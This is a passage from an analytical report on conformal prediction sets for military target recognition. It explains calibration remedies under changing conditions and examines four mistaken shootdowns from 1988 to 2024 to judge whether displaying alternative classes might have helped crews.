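The proposed remedies require different information. Most importantly, only some of them require someone to find out what each object really was while the system is in use.

| Remedy | Main condition | Needs prompt ground truth in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting calibration cases | The designer knows how conditions have changed | No |
| An "unknown" class | Unlisted objects look different to the classifier | No |
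| Calibrating on selected cases | The selection follows a fixed rule | No |
| Updating the threshold from feedback | The true class becomes known soon after each case | Yes |

#### Reweighting

Reweighting gives more influence to calibration cases from conditions that have become more common. Hullman and colleagues note that such methods need additional knowledge about the shift. Suppose fog affected 20% of the tracks in the calibration data but affects half of the tracks in a new area. Each foggy track should then count four times as much as a clear-weather track.

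Suppose 4 of the earlier 19 calibration tracks came from fog, including the one with the highest nonconformity score, 0.93. Each fog track has weight 4 and each of the others has weight 1, so the total weight is 4 × 4 + 15 = 31. A new clear-weather track raises the total to 32, but its own weight can't be counted toward coverage because its score could be higher than all the others. For 90% coverage, the calibration tracks scoring at or below the threshold must therefore have a combined weight of at least 0.9 × 32 = 28.8. Those scoring up to 0.85 have a combined weight of only 27, so the threshold rises from 0.85 to 0.93.

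A new track in fog brings the total weight to 35, and the threshold must cover 31.5 of it. The calibration tracks account for only 31, so no finite threshold is high enough, and the set must contain all four classes. The guarantee holds, but with only four foggy calibration tracks it is useless in fog. If there were no foggy calibration tracks, the designer could not reweight at all. The method also assumes that fog affects the classifier the same way in the new area as in the old one.

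#### An "unknown" class

*Open set recognition in synthetic aperture radar* uses real images from SAMPLE, a part of MSTAR, to test Openmax, which adds an "unknown" output to a classifier. Openmax compares an input's internal values in the network with the average values for each class. If the input is further away than nearly all the training examples, Openmax moves some of the score to "unknown". The result depends heavily on how the designer models the most distant training examples. *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) instead scores how identifiable each target is, using measures of similarity and dissimilarity.

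Conformal prediction can limit false alarms from an "unknown" class. If the system displays "unknown" only when every listed class has a p-value of 0.05 or less, this will happen to at most 5% of listed objects, if conditions match calibration. Conformal prediction can't limit how many unlisted objects go unnoticed, because that depends on how much they resemble the listed ones. A designer could calibrate on examples of unlisted vehicles, but the guarantee would apply only to similar vehicles, and a new enemy weapon may not be similar.

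#### Coverage for selected cases

If a fixed rule decides which tracks a crew considers engaging, the designer can apply the same rule to the calibration tracks and compute the threshold only from those it selects. This makes the calibration tracks comparable with the new tracks that the rule selects. Rules that compare tracks with each other, such as "show the ten most threatening", need more complex methods. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* describes one that limits the expected share of wrong sets among those the user sees.

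If officers consider engaging a track because of its position, an intelligence report or a feeling that something is wrong, nobody can apply exactly the same selection to old recordings, because the crew's judgment doesn't follow a fixed rule. Selected cases are also scarce. If a rule selects one track in 100, a navy needs about 10,000 labelled tracks to get 100 selected ones, just above the minimum for a 99% coverage target.

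#### Feedback

The remaining approach adjusts the threshold after each case, so the designer doesn't have to know how conditions have changed. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Gibbs and Candès from 2021 on such methods. Their basic rule replaces the fixed error rate with a working rate, $\alpha_t$, and updates it once the true class is known:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

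Here $e_t$ is 1 if the last set omitted the true class and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the steps. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, an omission lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes later sets longer. A correct set raises the rate by 0.001, so nine correct sets balance one omission, and in the long run about 10% of sets omit the true class even if the data keep changing.

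The mathematical guarantee can take a very large number of tracks to tighten. With these settings, it ensures only that the omission rate after 1,000 tracks is no higher than about 19%. It is also an average over time, so it doesn't apply to any particular track. The rule can react to a new threat only after sets have started to fail.

The method fails without feedback. If the system counted every unresolved track as correct, 100 such tracks would raise the working rate from 0.10 to 0.20 and shorten the sets with no evidence that shorter sets were safe. Ignoring unresolved tracks avoids that error but can bias the threshold, because the updates would come mostly from airliners. An airliner that answers a radio call is soon identified, but a hostile aircraft that turns away may never be. If the crew shoots down a target, its true identity may emerge only from wreckage or an investigation.

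## Accident investigations: what crews were shown and how long they had

When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can reconstruct what the crew saw and how long it had to decide. Four such cases, from 1988 to 2024, give an idea of the conditions in which a display of alternatives would have to work. None of the accounts describes a crew with a prediction set, so the judgments below about whether one would have helped cannot be tested.

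### An airliner labelled as a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system could track many aircraft at once. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type, so people had to do that.

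The airliner took off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and the ship's crew first designated it "unidentified assumed hostile". A sailor then picked up a code through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which queries an aircraft's transponder by radio and reads the reply. Intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14 fighters, so he announced an F-14, which became the track's label. The airliner was not sending the code. The sailor's equipment was still set to the distance of the airfield after the airliner had moved on, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

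One officer suggested that the track might be a commercial aircraft. Nobody else in the ship's command centre questioned the F-14 label.

The captain decided to fire 7 minutes and 5 seconds after the ship first detected the airliner. By then he had known of a possible threat for about four minutes. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, estimated that the captain actually had less than one minute to decide. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain kept his main screen on the gunboats.

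In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's recordings show that it was climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the altitude readout in front of him, and the large shared screens couldn't show altitude in real time. Crist favoured an explanation called "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure they face an attack reject data that don't fit.

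The reviewers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crist thought the last false report of a descent may have been pivotal. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it unlikely that either the altitude report or the F-14 label had changed the outcome. He mainly blamed Iran, for starting the fight with the gunboats and letting an airliner fly into it. Both men considered the captain's decision reasonable given what his crew had told him. But they were judging their own side, and the investigators had neither the flight recorder nor the wreckage.

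If the Chairman was right, the set {fighter, airliner} would not have saved the airliner. He argued that without the F-14 label the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. A set that included "fighter" would have left the captain in the same position. Only a set without "fighter" would have given him a clear reason to hold fire, and the radar data might not have supported one. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, within the 350 to 400 knots at which Iranian F-14s patrolled, although they climbed at only about 250 knots. A classifier that also received the stray IFF code would probably have scored "fighter" higher.

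A prediction set might have helped the officer who suggested a commercial aircraft, because a possibility is harder to ignore when it is on the screen. The 1988 screens had room for one, since operators could attach a label of up to 24 characters to any track and "F-14 OR AIRLINER" takes 16. But a simple sign that the aircraft was climbing would have directly contradicted the false report, and the Chairman recommended that the Navy look into adding one.

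The crew also tried querying the track, the action with the lowest expected loss over most of the range in the earlier missile-or-airliner example. *Vincennes* sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the international one, and got no answer. If, for example, hostile aircraft ignore 95% of warnings and busy airline crews miss 30%, an unanswered warning raises the probability that an aircraft is hostile from 50% to 76%. A query can therefore make a crew more likely to fire on an airliner whose pilots aren't listening.

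### A Tornado classified as a missile

A prediction set might have made more difference in Kuwait on 22 March 2003, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the battery's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at the soldiers. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. They had about one minute to decide, and the Ministry's summary doesn't mention them considering any other identity.

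The Patriot computer had classified the track from its flight path and other characteristics, including the missing IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent towards its base. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought narrower criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq, would have been better.

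The missing reply had other causes. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, a fault that didn't always trigger a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of air traffic.

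In this case a machine had assigned the wrong class, and there was an obvious alternative for it to list. If the soldiers had seen "anti-radiation missile, aircraft", they would have had a reason to wait. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. However, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms, so the soldiers might have fired anyway. Waiting could also have killed them if the missile had been real.

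A conformal set also might not have included "aircraft". Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 friendly aircraft have a failed transponder, and that all 10 get the set {missile}, as do 20 of the others. Coverage for friendly aircraft is still 97%. A designer who had calibrated friendly aircraft separately for a 95% target would see that the target was met, even though the set left out "aircraft" every time a transponder failed.

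To guarantee 95% coverage for friendly aircraft that don't reply, the designer would need at least 19 such cases for calibration. With one failure per 100 flights, that means recording about 1,900 flights. Deleting the IFF replies from ordinary recordings would be quicker, and should work as long as a failed transponder changes nothing else about the track.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran admitted days later that it had mistaken the plane for an American missile. In July 2020, Iran's Civil Aviation Organization attributed the shootdown to human error, a misaligned missile guidance system and a decision to fire without authorisation, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger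 plane* (2020).

Iran's final report again blamed an operator who misidentified the plane as hostile and fired without a commander's permission. Ukraine's foreign minister called the investigation biased and its evidence selective, according to the BBC's *Ukraine rejects Iran's final report on downing of flight PS752*.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity* reports that the plane, a Boeing 737, crashed about six minutes after departure. The operator therefore had less time than that between take-off and the first missile. What he saw on his screen and whether he considered that the target might be an airliner are much less certain than in the *Vincennes* case. The main account of his actions comes from the state whose forces fired the missiles.

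If Iran's explanation is correct, the error may have started before anyone classified the track. A misaligned system could show an airliner in the wrong place and on the wrong course. A classifier would then receive false positions, and a coverage guarantee based on correctly aligned equipment would not apply. The plane's size and speed might still have kept "airliner" in the prediction set, and an operator who saw it there might have been more willing to wait for permission, although a list of alternatives cannot make anyone ask for it. Closing the airspace to airliners would have protected the passengers whatever the operator saw.

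### Two jets returning to their carrier

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that both jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the ship's crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Such missiles were a plausible threat. A US official says in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* that the carrier's group had shot down two of them and two attack drones, and that there were reports of more drones in the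 air.

According to the investigation's timeline, the ship fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Neither Air Force Times nor TWZ reports how long the crew had been considering the tracks. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer supervising the group's operations gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it.

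The official summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives three contributing causes: *Gettysburg* had trained too little with the rest of the group, people on board did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough, and the group lacked cohesion. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology and called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

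The ship's IFF equipment had frequent faults, and the people on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions between ships and jets had gone down for about three hours earlier that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

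The missing replies looked like much stronger evidence of a hostile track than they were, because the crew didn't know about the IFF fault. Suppose one approaching track in ten is hostile and hostile tracks never reply. If the equipment works and only 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, a track that doesn't reply has a 92% chance of being hostile. If the equipment is faulty and 60% of friendly aircraft appear not to reply, the chance is 16%.

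Like the reject option described earlier, the tag "unknown" named no candidates, so the crew relied on what they expected to see. The set {cruise missile, fighter} would at least have named the alternative. It would also have been unusually good evidence about allegiance. The reported attackers were missiles and drones, so a fighter was very likely to be American.

Even so, people who believed that every friendly jet had landed might well have picked "cruise missile" from that set. The set {fighter} would have been harder to dismiss if the radar had collected enough data to support it. Working IFF equipment would have been more useful than either set, since it would have identified the jets as friendly.

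### Errors that a list could and couldn't address

The investigators described several kinds of error, often in the same case. The last column of the table is this report's judgment, not an investigator's finding.

| Error | Examples | Would a listed alternative have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification by a machine | Patriot computer classified a Tornado as a missile | Possibly, if the set had included "aircraft" |
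| Misread track | *Vincennes* crew reported a climbing aircraft as descending | Probably not |
| Missing or misleading identification signal | Stray code on *Vincennes*; no IFF reply from the Tornado; faulty IFF on *Gettysburg* | Probably not, unless calibration included such failures |
| Faulty procedure | Unauthorised firing at flight 752; late response to the call to stop on *Gettysburg* | No |
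| Expectation | *Vincennes* crew expected an attack; *Gettysburg* crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed | Probably not, because people can pick the member they expect |

Only the Tornado case clearly began with a machine assigning the wrong type. On *Vincennes*, a person applied the F-14 label, and on *Gettysburg*, the tag gave no type. For flight 752, how much of the error was the machine's and how much was human depends on how far one accepts Iran's account.

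The Tornado's crew would probably have survived if its transponder had worked, if the Patriot criteria had been narrower or if the soldiers had waited. A prediction set could also prevent an accident without addressing its main cause, by making the operators pause at the right moment. In each of these cases, though, a repair or a better procedure looks more dependable.

### Seconds, screens and failing equipment

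The *Vincennes* investigation gives a rough idea of how long the crew had to read a display. The airliner was approaching at 5 to 6 miles a minute, so it came about a mile closer every ten seconds. The captain had permission to fire at 20 miles and chose to wait, but he felt he had to act before the aircraft came much closer than 10. Reading two names would have used up very little of that distance, while discussing a long list could have used most of it.

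The information on a display also has to reach the person making the decision. The captain of *Vincennes* was watching gunboats and relied on his adviser for information about aircraft. A prediction set on the adviser's console would have helped only if the adviser had read it and passed it on. He didn't look at the altitude readout that was already there. If he had reported only the first candidate in the set, the captain would still have heard a single label.

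All four shootdowns involved aircraft that had just taken off or were coming in to land. Designers should measure coverage separately for these phases, because it could be good overall but poor near airfields and carriers. Four cases are too few to show that these phases are especially dangerous.

The cases also don't support a general rule that crews should trust their equipment more or less. The radar on *Vincennes* had the correct altitude, but people acted on a false report instead. The Patriot crew trusted a wrong classification, and the *Gettysburg* crew didn't know that its IFF equipment was faulty. A prediction set built from the same inputs would have been affected by the same faults, so a crew would also need to see which inputs were working.

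### Missing cases and missing comparisons

Armed forces publish investigations mainly when something has gone badly wrong. The missiles and drones that the *Truman* group correctly shot down get a sentence or two in the press, with no reconstruction of what each operator saw. Without such reconstructions, we cannot tell whether labels like "unknown" usually led crews to the right decision.

Reports on mistaken shootdowns also leave out the opposite error, waiting too long to fire. In May 1987, Iraq attacked the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake. The US military then revised its rules to make clear that ships in the Gulf didn't have to wait for someone to shoot first. A display that made crews more hesitant could prevent a mistaken shootdown like the one by the *Vincennes*, but it could also make crews too slow to respond to an attack like the one on the *Stark*.

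Suppose that crews with single labels handle 1,000 threatening tracks, shoot down four friendly or civilian aircraft and let two missiles through. With prediction sets, they shoot down one friendly or civilian aircraft but let six missiles through because they take longer to decide. Reports on mistaken shootdowns would show a fall from four to one, even though total serious errors rose from six to seven.

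None of the four cases includes a comparison crew that faced the same track with a different display. Investigators also know the right answer from the start, which makes the clues that pointed to it stand out more than they would have at the time. The investigations can therefore establish conditions and probable causes, but not how any display affects how often crews are right. The simulator test with naval teams did compare displays, but it did not test prediction sets.

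### Displays in service

The official documents on *Vincennes* and the Tornado describe screens that showed one identity at a time for each track. On *Vincennes*, the identity changed from "unidentified assumed hostile" to "F-14", and the Patriot screen showed one symbol for the Tornado.

Navy officials told TWZ that they had spent more than $55 million since the *Gettysburg* shootdown correcting faults in Aegis. They described a problem in how IFF works with other systems, which affected many ships. Fixing it addresses a cause of the shootdown, but it doesn't give crews a list of alternatives when a track's identity is in doubt.

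These records don't show whether any armed force now uses a target-recognition aid that displays several candidates or states a coverage rate. Two of them concern equipment from 1988 and 2003, and the Navy heavily redacted the public version of the *Gettysburg* investigation. A manufacturer's claim of "95% accuracy" wouldn't show this either, because accuracy normally refers to the top label. To be meaningful, a coverage claim would have to include the rate for each class, the average size of the sets, and the conditions in which the manufacturer collected the calibration cases, including how many had missing or false IFF replies.
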